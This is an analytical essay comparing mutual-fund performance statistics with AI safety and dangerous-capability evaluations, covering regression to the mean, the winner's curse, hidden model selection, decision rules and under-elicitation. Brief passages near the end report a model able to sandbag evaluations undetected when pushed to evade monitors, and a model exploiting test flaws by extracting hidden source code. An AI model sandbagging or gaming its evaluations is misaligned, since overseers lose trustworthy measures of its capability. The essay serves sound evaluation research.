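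Independent luck can't explain one pattern in the same scorecard. Among funds investing in large companies, 49% of those in the bottom quarter for 2020–2022 were in the top quarter for 2023–2025, while only 6% of those in the top quarter stayed there. If luck were independent between periods, both figures would be about 25% or slightly less. The likely explanation is that funds with similar investments rise and fall together as those investments go in and out of favour. Ganti and colleagues attribute the lack of persistence among these funds to luck rather than skill, which seems too simple. A persistence count can mislead in either direction when the same influence affects many of the things being ranked.

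### Two reasons why skill might not persist

Fama and French object that persistence tests sort funds into ten groups using short records. One year of returns is so noisy that the winning group consists mostly of lucky funds, with the skilled ones scattered across all ten. The next year's results can then look random even if many managers are skilled. This was one reason they used funds' full histories and the bootstrap instead.

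Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, offer a different explanation, in which skill is real and investors recognise it. A good record attracts money, and a larger fund is harder to run well because its own trades move prices. In their model, investors keep adding money until

estimated skill = cost per dollar invested + fee.

At that point the fund is no better than a passive investment. Suppose a manager can beat the benchmark by 3% a year before costs and charges 1%. Trading costs are 0.5% when the fund has $100 million, and rise by another 0.5% for every further $100 million. The first investors beat the benchmark by 1.5% a year. Once the fund reaches $400 million, trading costs of 2% and the 1% charge use up the whole 3%. The manager is as skilled as before, but the skill now results in a larger fund and a higher income for the manager instead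 of better returns for investors.

The evidence that this fully explains low persistence is mixed. The model predicts that investors should do as well in active funds as in passive ones, but Fama and French found that the money in active funds earned about 0.8% to 1% a year less than comparable passive portfolios. In an early version of their study, Reuter and Zitzewitz compared funds with almost identical returns that fell on either side of a cutoff for a published star rating, so that the higher-rated one attracted more money. The extra money hurt performance, but generally by less than the model assumes and by too little to explain why persistence is so low. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argued that the model also mishandles changes in fund size that come from investment returns.

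The two objections have different implications for a safety test that developers train against after its publication. If Fama and French's problem is the main one, a model may lose its lead because the test was too small to rank models. The lead should then fade as soon as an evaluator tries new items, whether or not anyone has trained on the test, and an evaluator can fix the problem by adding more items.

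Competition erases a lead more slowly. Suppose a model leads on a public refusal test because its developer has found a better training method. Other developers study the requests their own models failed and train on similar ones until they catch up. The lead disappears from the public test, but the first model may still be safer on requests the test does not cover. Adding more items like those already in the test would not reveal this difference.

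An evaluator could tell these cases apart by writing extra items at the start and keeping them private. If the lead was noise, it will be much smaller on the private items from the first day. If it was real and competitors trained narrowly, it will appear on the private items and remain there after it disappears from the public ones. The comparison with funds is loose, because extra money worsens a skilled manager's results, while a test's popularity doesn't change the model that leads it. But in both cases, the fact that a lead fades after publication is poor evidence that it was never real.

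### How much of a gain to expect again

Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. If true changes and errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate of the true change behind a measured change *d* is

*m* + *w* × (*d* − *m*), where *w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + SE²).

Here *m* is the average true change across comparable comparisons, *τ* is the standard deviation of the true changes, and SE is the standard error of the measured change. The weight *w* is the share of the variance in measured changes that comes from differences in the true changes. Berk and Green use the same weight to model how investors revise their opinion of a manager after one year of returns.

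Suppose that versions differ by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the standard error is 2 points. Then *w* = 1 / (1 + 4), or one fifth, so a measured gain of 5 points predicts a true gain of 1 point. The prediction depends heavily on the size of the test:

| Standard error (points) | Share of a gain expected to recur | True gain expected behind a measured 5 points |
|---|---|---|
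| 0.5 | 80% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.3 |

With a standard error of 2 points, the 5-point gain has a *z*-score of 2.5 and a p-value of about 0.01. Under these assumptions, there is still a 13% chance that the new version is no better or even worse, and the true gain is very unlikely to exceed 3 points. The measured gain may therefore be several times too large, even though it is statistically significant and most readers would take it as solid evidence of a large improvement.

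The developer can estimate *τ* from past comparisons. In the earlier example of 60 comparisons, *τ* was 1.5 points and the standard error was 2. The weight is then 2.25 / 6.25, or 36%, so for a reported gain of 3 points, the estimated true gain is about 1.1 points. If a new training method raised scores by an average of 2 points across categories, the estimate for a category that rose by 5 points should shrink towards 2 rather than towards zero. With a weight of one fifth, that estimate would be 2.6 points.

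For funds, the weight is very small. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* describes a study by Bradford Cornell of 1,034 funds in which about 92% of the variation in yearly performance was noise. A fund that finished 10 points above the average one year would be expected to finish only 0.8 points above it the next.

The formula also helps to judge Fama and French's objection. They estimated that true alphas before expenses have a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year. Carhart (1997), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, uses simulations in which a typical fund's yearly result differs from its true alpha by 5%. With these figures, *w* is only 6%. The top tenth of funds in one year would have beaten the benchmark by about 9% on average, but their true alphas would average about 0.5%. Ranking on five years of results raises the true average to about 1.1%, roughly what funds charge. An investor would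 therefore see little or no persistence after costs, even though many managers had real skill. Carhart ranked funds on up to five years of returns and learned no more about their future performance. We would expect this if managers had little skill, but it is also close to what we would expect with the amount of skill Fama and French estimated.

### Four ways to check a safety gain

An evaluator can check a gain in at least four ways, which differ in what they keep the same:

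| Check | What it can rule out if the gain recurs | What could still explain the gain |
|---|---|---|
| New run on the same items | Luck in the answers | Luck in the items, or a biased judge |
| New items of the same kind | Luck in the answers and the items | A biased judge, or an improvement limited to this kind of item |
| Another test of the same trait | A peculiarity of one test | A peculiarity that both tests share |
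| The next version | A gain that occurred in only one version | The same biased judge, or a different cause in each version |

Rerunning the evaluation on the same items is the easiest check, but it is also the one that most overstates the gain. Suppose the standard error of 2 points in the example above consists of 1.6 points of answer noise and 1.2 points of item noise (the squares add up to 4). In a new run on the same items, the evaluator should expect a gain of about 2.4 points, compared with the original 5, because the item noise repeats along with the true gain. On new items, the expected gain is 1 point. An evaluator who relied on the new run would conclude that about half the original gain was real, when the best estimate is a fifth.

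New items give an unbiased estimate of the true change if the evaluator writes them in the same way and gives them to both versions. But a retest of the same size is as noisy as the original. In the example, it would show a decline about a third of the time, even though the expected gain is positive. A failed retest is therefore weak evidence that the gain was entirely luck, and it makes sense to use more items the second time. The evaluator should also report the new result by itself or combine both results with the formula above, because a simple average would still contain half of the original luck.

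Looking for the gain on a different test of the same trait is a more demanding check, and a failure is harder to interpret. A model could easily improve on one honesty test, such as AA-Omniscience, but not on another, such as MASK, because they measure different behaviour. Even two implementations of the same test can give different results, as they did for Anthropic's virology test.

The next version's score is the closest equivalent to next year's returns. If a new training method caused the gain, and the developer keeps using the method, later versions should have the gain too. If they don't, the original gain may still have been real, because other changes in training can undo it. The evaluator should compare the next version with the version before the gain, because a lucky score in the version between them would inflate the first change and reduce the second.

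### Do safety gains carry over?

OpenAI's April table covers four successive versions, which allows a small analysis of this last kind. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, five scores (harassment, hate, self-harm, violence and sexual content involving minors) rose by more than 3 points. GPT-5.5 still scored above GPT-5.1 on all five and kept about three-quarters of the total gain. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, four scores rose by 0.7 to 2.6 points, but GPT-5.5 did not score above GPT-5.2 on any of them. These four include self-harm and nonviolent illicit behaviour, the two categories in which OpenAI had reported significant improvements in March.

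Eight scores changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and seven of them then moved in the opposite direction in GPT-5.5. If the true scores had not changed, about two-thirds of such changes would still reverse, because both steps share the same GPT-5.4 score, and seven or more out of eight would reverse about 20% of the time. The reversals are therefore what we would expect from noise. They don't prove that the March improvements were noise, since GPT-5.5 may really have become worse in some categories, and OpenAI has a specific explanation for the fall in the hate score.

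The persistence of the large early gains is more encouraging, but probably overstated. If GPT-5.1 scored low by chance, that would inflate both the original gain and the part that seemed to last. OpenAI also built the test from conversations that its existing models handled badly. If GPT-5.1 was one of those models, an equally safe successor would tend to score higher because it would not have exactly the same weaknesses. A new set of conversations, chosen without looking at any model's answers, would avoid this second problem.

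Nine categories from one developer are very little evidence. A proper study would follow many safety scores across several model versions, with new test items each time, and calculate what share of the gains recurs. Developers have the data for this, at least for the tests they have run on every version.

### The winner's curse

Selection is the main reason why gains fade. A single score is as likely to be too high as too low. But if we look at many scores and pick out the highest, we tend to pick one with a lucky error. This overstatement is called the winner's curse, and it grows with the number of candidates. If all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the best of two will be too high by 0.56 standard errors on average, the best of 12 by 1.6, and the best of 27 by 2.0. Readers cause the same problem when they pick the most striking row of a table, and so do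 researchers when they follow up their largest effect. (This may be why Kaplan's effect on self-interest was smaller in the main experiment than in the preliminary one, although the experiments also differed in other ways.)

*SOTA or Luck?*, by Sikun Xu and colleagues, estimates the size of the curse on public leaderboards and corrects for it. The method needs every model's result on every task:

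1. Draw a random sample of tasks with replacement, using fewer tasks than the test contains. For a test with 500 tasks, the sample has 268.
2. Rank all the models on the sample and find the winner.
3. Subtract the winner's score on the full test from its score on the sample. The difference is usually positive, because the winner won partly by suiting the sample.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and average the differences.
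5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a full test is less noisy than the smaller samples. Subtract the result from the leader's published score.

The sample is smaller than the test because the ordinary bootstrap works poorly when models are nearly tied. It treats the small gaps in the published scores as real, so the same models win too often. In smaller samples, noise is much larger than these gaps, so the winner among nearly tied models varies from sample to sample, as it would on entirely new tasks.

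Xu and colleagues applied this correction to SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from real software projects. In a snapshot from February 2026, two of the 173 entries shared the lead with 79.2%. The correction lowers both to 78.3%, which implies that the original scores were 0.9 points too high. During 2025, the record on this test rose 13 times, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. Thirteen entries were too close to the leaders to separate from them.

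This comparison is a useful warning, but it does not show that those seven records were luck. The 0.9-point overstatement applies to the leaders in the snapshot. Each earlier record-holder had also benefited from selection, so part of the overstatement cancels when one record replaces another. The estimate also varies somewhat with the method, and was 1.1 to 1.2 points in a robustness check that drew the tasks in different ways.

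Across 14 leaderboards, the correction for overstatement in the top model's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest correction was for a test with only 50 tasks. Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks, just as halving a standard error does.

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues split each test's tasks randomly in half, chose the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. They did this 200 times for each of the 14 leaderboards. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 points after it. These errors would be smaller on the full leaderboards, because they have more tasks than each half.

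These figures are averages over many splits, and the correction helps much less on any single leaderboard. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, it cut the average overstatement from 1.41 to 0.21 points. But the typical error in the winner's score, in either direction, fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because the correction removes most of the upward bias but leaves most of the ordinary noise. It also can't correct for candidates that never appeared on the leaderboard.

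### Candidates nobody sees

Developers often test several variants of a model in private and submit only the best. According to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026), Singh and colleagues documented in 2025 that Meta had tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform that ranks models through head-to-head comparisons, then released the best one. If an outsider doesn't know how many variants there were or how similar they were, no single correction for this selection is right.

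Yang and Chen therefore ask how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand. They start from the least favourable case, in which every variant is exactly as good as the competitor. The chance that the best of *k* variants leads by more than *x* is then the average, over the possible values of *G*, of

1 − Φ( (*x* − *G*) / √(1 − *ρ*) )^*k*.

*G* is the luck shared by all the variants' leads, for example because the competitor had a bad run. *ρ* is the correlation between the variants' scores, Φ is the probability that a standard bell curve assigns to values below a given number, and *x* is measured in standard errors of a single score. For a given lead, the formula gives the largest number of variants at which the lead is still significant. A lead might still be significant with as many as 17 hidden variants if their scores have a correlation of at least 0.56, but not with 27.

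Picking the best of several variants inflates the measured gain less when the variants are similar, because chance tends to raise or lower their scores together. In a range of scenarios, 27 related variants required the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, which is a lead of roughly 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors. A one-sided test of a single model requires 1.64.

The relevant correlation can be hard to guess. In one family of small models, the variants' answers had a correlation of 0.90 across all items, but their overall scores had a correlation of only 0.46. The overall score averaged two tests, one with 14,042 items and one with 1,319. The variants differed more on the smaller test, which was also much noisier and contributed 91% of the score's variance. A safety index that gives equal weight to categories of very different sizes would have the same weakness, because luck in the smallest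 category could decide which variant wins.

In practice, hidden selection was often a secondary problem. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard was better than the model just below it. For 391 claims, the lead was not significant even without hidden variants. One of the other three claims would no longer be supported if there had been as few as three variants.

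Fund companies have a similar practice called incubation. A company starts several funds with its own money, waits, and opens only some of them to the public. In *Mutual Fund Incubation*, Evans (2010) found that incubated funds beat other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk, and that this advantage disappeared once they were open to the public. *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*, an article from Evans's business school, Darden, adds that companies had incubated almost a quarter of the new funds in the study. One firm started about a dozen, and one of these returned 30%. After the firm opened it to the public, its performance was mediocre, but investors still put in more than $2 billion.

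The remedy is to ignore the results that led to the choice. Evans found that leaving out returns from before a fund was publicly available removes the bias, while leaving out small funds does not. Fama and French, who had used a size limit, repeated their analysis for 1999 to 2006 with public start dates and found almost no difference, so the problem may be serious for individual new funds but matter little for the industry as a whole. For a model, the equivalent is to discard the scores the developer used to choose it and test the chosen version again.

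Survivorship bias arises later, when failures are dropped from the record. Many fund databases contain only funds that still exist. Carhart calculated that leaving out the closed funds overstates average returns by 0.17% a year in one-year samples, 0.43% in five-year samples and about 1% in samples longer than 15 years. The bias grows with sample length because funds usually close after several bad years rather than just one. A longer period gives more chances for such a run, and a fund that is still open has avoided them all.

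Missing failures also distort measured persistence. If funds close after repeated losses, those that lost twice disappear from the data while those that won once and lost once remain, so persistence looks weaker than it is. If a single terrible year can close a fund, the bias can go the other way, because only the risky funds that win stay in the data, and those are likely to be near the top again. A developer's published scores could have either bias if it abandons candidates that do badly on safety tests. The published versions would then look better than what its training methods usually produce, and outsiders would have trouble telling how reliably good scores persist.

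### Choosing a checkpoint by its safety score

The evidence on the winner's curse in AI models comes from capability leaderboards, so the 0.9 points from SWE-bench Verified is not an estimate of the effect on a refusal test. But the same reasoning applies to a common decision in safety work. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may release the one with the best safety score.

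Suppose 12 checkpoints answer the same 200 harmful requests, and each has a true refusal rate of 90%. Item noise affects all the checkpoints alike, so only answer noise can make their scores differ. If answer noise has a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest score will be too high by about 1.6 standard errors, or 2.4 points, on average. The developer would then announce a refusal rate of about 92.4% for a model that is no safer than the other 11.

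Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score is still sensible when the checkpoints really differ. If their true refusal rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner will appear about 2.9 points better than the average checkpoint but will really be about 0.9 points better, so its score overstates the gain by a factor of about three.

When refusal rates are close to 100%, the overstatement is small in percentage points but can be large compared with the number of failures. If 12 checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 1% and each is tested on 1,000 harmful requests, the lowest measured failure rate will typically be about 0.6%. A reader would think the developer had eliminated more than a third of the failures.

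The winner's curse affects only scores that influenced the choice. If the developer chose the checkpoint for its coding ability, its refusal score is about as reliable as any other, unless the same errors affect both. The developer can therefore use one set of requests to choose the checkpoint and a new set to measure how safe it is. If there are too few requests for both, the correction from *SOTA or Luck?* is a reasonable substitute, as long as the developer includes the results of every checkpoint it considered. Outsiders can't apply the correction without those results, but the developer could at least disclose how many checkpoints it considered and whether the reported score comes from the requests used to choose between them.

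## Dangerous-capability tests and the cost of a missed change

The concern in a dangerous-capability test is that capability has increased. A small, noisy test will rarely prove an increase, so a developer who waits for proof will usually conclude that nothing has changed.

Suppose the old version completes 20% of the tasks in such a test. There is a 10% chance that the new version's true rate has risen to 30%, and otherwise it is unchanged. With 50 independent trials per version, a real rise would be statistically significant only about 21% of the time. A non-significant result is therefore very weak evidence of safety, and lowers the probability of a rise only from 10% to about 8%. A power of 80% requires

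(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 290

trials per version. After a non-significant result in a test of that size, the probability of a rise is about 2%.

Whether 8% is low enough depends on the costs. If a missed rise is *R* times as costly as an unnecessary precaution, taking the precaution has the lower expected cost whenever the probability of a rise exceeds

1 / (1 + *R*).

With *R* = 20, this is about 5%, so the developer should take precautions after the small test, even though it showed no significant change, but not after the large one.

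### Three rules for when to act

A developer could act on a dangerous-capability test result by adding safeguards, restricting access or delaying a release. Under a significance rule, the developer acts only if the score has risen by a statistically significant amount. Under a margin rule, the developer acts unless the data rule out a rise of a chosen size, for example 10 points. This is the upper half of an equivalence test, so the developer acts if the measured rise plus 1.645 standard errors reaches 10 points. Under an upper-bound rule, the developer looks only at the new version and acts if the upper 95% confidence bound on its score reaches a level considered dangerous, for example 30%.

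The table shows how often each rule leads to action when the old version's true rate is 20%:

| Rule | 50 trials, no change (%) | 50 trials, rise to 30% (%) | 290 trials, no change (%) | 290 trials, rise to 30% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significance | 2.5 | 21 | 2.5 | 80 |
| Margin of 10 points | 65 | 95 | 9 | 95 |
| Upper bound of 30% | 56 | 96 | 1 | 96 |

With 50 trials, the significance rule misses most real rises, and the other two rules usually raise an alarm when nothing has changed. No rule can make up for the lack of data, but the rules differ in who bears the consequences. Under the significance rule, a developer who wants to release a model benefits from running a small test. Under the other two, a small test usually delays the release, so the developer has a reason to run a larger one.

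The margin rule can miss a gradual increase. If each of five successive versions scores 5 points higher than the last, every version could pass when the tests are large, although the total rise is 25 points. The developer can avoid this by always comparing with the same early version. The upper-bound rule doesn't have this problem, but someone has to decide which score is dangerous, and that is often much harder than measuring a difference.

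### When the model never succeeds

A model that fails every trial may still succeed occasionally. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% bound,

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

No successes in 50 trials is therefore compatible with a true success rate of nearly 6%. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 trials without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. One success in 50 trials raises the bound to about 9%.

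The trials have to be independent. If the 50 trials are ten attempts at each of five tasks, and the model either always or never succeeds at a given task, the evaluator has only five independent results. The model might then be able to do up to 45% of such tasks.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Tests on people are even harder to make large enough. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and 76 people to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.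 The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) succeeded, a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no sign that models helped people complete the whole sequence, but it could not rule out that they raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%. This result gives no reason to act under the significance rule, but it does under a margin rule that treats a doubling as dangerous, because the interval includes ratios above 2.

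Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed, which would have given a power of 90%. The internet group's actual completion rate was much lower. At that rate, they calculate a power of about 36% to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling.

Other results suggest the models helped somewhat. The model group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly on growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though none of these differences was significant. For 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the model group reached the step, but these results are not independent, because nobody reaches a late step without completing the earlier ones. A statistical analysis pooling all five tasks estimates a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after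 seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Mid-2025 models probably gave novices a modest benefit, and an increase of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely. Current models are much more capable, so the trial cannot set an upper limit on their benefit.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, reports capability as a time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. To calculate it, METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

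chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *t* is the task length, *h* is the time horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls. METR (2026) explained in a March note that it computes the confidence intervals separately for each model, using a bootstrap that draws groups of similar tasks, then tasks within each group, then attempts at each task.

The intervals are wide. The next table uses METR's January estimates (METR, 2026), except for Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The last column is a rough *z*-score, calculated from the log horizons by treating the two models' errors as independent.

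| Models | Earlier horizon, hours (95% interval) | Later horizon, hours (95% interval) | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 | 1.0 (0.5–1.8) | 1.7 (1.0–2.8) | 1.3 |
| o3, GPT-5 | 2.0 (1.2–3.4) | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) | 1.3 |
| Opus 4, Opus 4.5 | 1.7 (1.0–2.8) | 5.3 (2.8–12.2) | 2.5 |
| Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 5.3 (2.8–12.2) | 12.0 (5.3–66) | 1.1 |

The intervals overlap in three of the four rows and just touch in the other. (METR corrected a modelling mistake between January and March, so the last row is only approximate.) Two models with overlapping intervals may still differ in capability. All models attempt largely the same tasks, so much of the error should cancel in a comparison. The step from o3 to GPT-5 would be significant if the errors in the two logarithms had a correlation above about 0.6, and the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 if it were above about 0.8. METR could test whether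 these steps are significant by drawing the same tasks for both models in each bootstrap sample.

The trend is much more certain than any single step. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. This widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14%, but the estimated time for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every variation.

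A few tasks can have a large effect on one model's estimated time horizon. When METR left out the 34 tasks that are publicly available, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7, mainly because of a handful of tasks it was unusually good at. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%.

The upper bounds are the least reliable part, which is a problem for any safety rule based on them. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest it had. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that task set. More runs would not help, because the set lacks long tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research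 were also getting harder to measure.

A margin such as "no more than a doubling" also allows different gains in capability at different points on this scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

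### Under-elicitation

All these intervals describe how well a model did under the conditions of the test. Under-elicitation is the failure to draw out what a model can do, for example because it had poor tools, unclear instructions or too little time. Unlike chance variation, it pushes every run in the same direction, so more trials only narrow the interval around the wrong value. If a model could do 30% of the tasks with good tools but does 20% with the evaluator's, the upper bound will typically be about 24% after 290 trials and about 21% after 10,000.

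METR found an effect of this kind when it moved its tests to different software. It ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and new software, and paired tests showed that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old. The estimated horizon for o3 was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. METR suspects that the old software's prompts and tools suited these two models slightly better.

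People can also fail to get the most out of a model. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which novices have trouble recognising. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone probably would not have helped. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since skilled users or better tools might achieve more.

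A model might also deliberately underperform, or "sandbag". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes adversarial tests in which the model, when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, could sandbag evaluations without being detected. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of low capability than it used to be, although these tests do not show that the model sandbags when nobody asks it to.

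The remedy is to change the test conditions by using better tools, other prompts, longer time limits, versions trained not to refuse, and testers who know both the subject and the model. If one of these changes raises the score substantially, the earlier upper bound was too low, however many runs it was based on. Cheating causes the opposite error, making a model seem more capable than it is. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model sometimes exploited flaws in METR's tests, for example by extracting hidden source code. METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted such runs as failures. Counting them as successes pushed the estimate beyond the range METR considers reliable.

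### The best of many attempts

An average score describes a typical attempt, but an attacker can keep trying until one succeeds. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. This matters when the attacker can easily recognise a success, as with a program that breaks into a computer, but much less when checking each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory.

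Two models with the same average can have very different best-of-many scores. A model that succeeds 10% of the time at every task will solve about 65% of tasks at least once in ten attempts. One that always solves the same 10% of tasks and never solves the rest will still have a best-of-ten score of 10%.

Scoring a model by its best attempt also changes the noise. More attempts make an average more precise, but they raise a best-of-many score, so two versions are comparable only if they had the same number of attempts. Small errors grow when success rates are low. For example, a rise in the average from 2% to 3% lifts the best-of-ten score from 18% to 26%. Real differences almost disappear when success rates are high, and a fall in the average from 50% to 40% lowers the best-of-ten score by only half a percentage point.

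For scores on a continuous scale, the best of eight attempts is typically about 1.4 standard deviations above the average. This gap is a winner's curse only if the variation comes from scoring errors. If one attempt produced a better design, its high score is correct, but a user who can't test the designs would not know which one to pick.

The result of a dangerous-capability test can depend on whether a model is scored by its best attempt or its average. Anthropic's June system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a biology test that gave each model eight attempts at designing RNA sequences with a property the model had to work out from data. One of Mythos 5's attempts beat every design by the 57 people who had taken the same test. But Anthropic had defined its higher warning level by the average attempt, and by that measure Mythos 5 reached only the lower level, the 75th percentile of human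 participants.

### How developers judge a model near a threshold

Anthropic uses different burdens of proof for its two biological and chemical thresholds. The lower one, CB-1, covers giving people with basic technical training significant help with known types of weapon. Anthropic writes that it would classify Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". This is close to a margin rule, since uncertainty leads to more safeguards. On one virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the warning level of 0.80 and the 0.81 of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept the safeguards. It did not treat the lower score as a real decline, because the model had mainly given shorter answers that skipped steps the grading rewarded.

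The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed it but was close. Some of the strongest evidence of danger came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, designed a defence against a crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with specialists, which suggested that the model had made up for the missing expertise. A random ranking of the six teams would produce this result 20% of the time. Every team used the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

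A significance rule would discard such evidence. Anthropic instead weighed it against weaknesses expert testers had observed, such as poor judgement and few original ideas. It decided the model had not crossed the threshold, but still added filters that restrict advanced biology research in Fable 5, the model's public version. This seems a sensible response to an uncertain result.

It is less clear how anyone could check the judgement statistically, because the threshold is a description, not a score. Its wording has also changed. According to the May card for Claude Opus 4.8, a model used to meet the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Now it must be able to replace scarce world-class expertise. Anthropic considers this a clarification that would not alter its past conclusions. But the old wording might have led to a different conclusion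 for Mythos 5, because Anthropic believes the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic relied partly on the model being less capable than Mythos Preview, which it had already assessed. This saves a great deal of testing, but if the earlier assessment under-elicited Mythos Preview's capabilities, that error carries over to the assessment of Opus 4.8.

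Some warning levels require strong evidence of danger. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to design DNA that gets past the screening of companies that make DNA to order. The "low concern" level requires success for all ten target viruses with at least one screening method. A model that succeeded 90% of the time with each virus, independently, would reach that level in only 35% of tests. Mythos 5 succeeded with two of the ten, so the strict rule did not affect its result.

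### The case against precaution

Precautionary rules can make safe models look dangerous. With 290 trials per version, the margin rule gives a false alarm 9% of the time, so a developer running ten independent tests of this size would have about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm. With 50 trials per version, a false alarm in at least one of the ten tests would be almost certain.

An upper bound can also be high only because the test is poor. On METR's original tasks, Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4.8 hours with an upper bound of 21. After METR raised the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31, the estimate rose to 5.3 hours, but the upper bound fell to 12. A rule that restricted models with an upper bound above 16 hours would have restricted Opus 4.5 and then cleared it, although the model had not changed.

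Better evidence is sometimes impractical to get. Suppose models gave novices no advantage in a trial like that of Hong and colleagues. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of the completion rate, the trial would need roughly 360 people in each group, nearly five times as many as they recruited. Developers would have replaced the tested models by the time such a trial finished.

False alarms also do harm. When Fable 5's filters detect a restricted topic in Anthropic's apps, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic says it designed the filters for broad coverage so that it could launch sooner, and would make them more precise later. In the meantime, some researchers with harmless questions get worse answers. And if every new model crosses every threshold by default, no one can use the thresholds to decide which models need the most attention.

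These are good arguments against basing a drastic response on an upper bound from a small test, but they are much weaker against minor responses. The break-even probability, 1/(1 + *R*), depends on what the developer would do. If missing a real rise is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary retest, a retest is worthwhile whenever the probability of a rise is above 1%. If missing a rise is only three times as bad as withholding a useful model for a year, withholding the model is worthwhile only when the probability is above 25%. The 8% probability of a rise that remained after the non-significant test with 50 trials would justify the retest, and probably temporary filters, but not withholding the model.

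## Score changes that are not safety changes

A statistically significant difference between two sets of results shows that something changed, but not what changed. The new version may be safer, or it may give a kind of answer that the judge mislabels, refuse more requests of every kind, or recognise that someone is testing it. A larger test only makes the difference look more certain. To find the cause, an evaluator has to read the answers or change the test.

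### Answers that the judge gets wrong

For example, the hate score in OpenAI's April table fell from 94.3% to 86.8%, but the judge had counted translations of disallowed content as failures, although OpenAI's policies allow them. The models may still have behaved differently. If GPT-5.5 translated texts that GPT-5.4 had refused to translate, the drop reflected a real change in behavior, and arguably a small improvement.

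Developers can expose this error by reading the answers whose labels changed, correcting the judge's instructions and relabeling both versions' answers. OpenAI left the original score in the table with a footnote, so readers can't tell what the corrected scores would be. OpenAI also doesn't mention investigating the three categories that improved. Developers who examine only the declines will remove false regressions but keep false improvements, so they should read a sample of changes in both directions.

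Preparing the data can also distort a comparison. To test a new model, OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations, removes personal details, has the model write a new final answer, and labels that answer automatically. In April, GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 on this test. OpenAI suspected that removing the personal details had produced false positives, perhaps more for one version than for the other.

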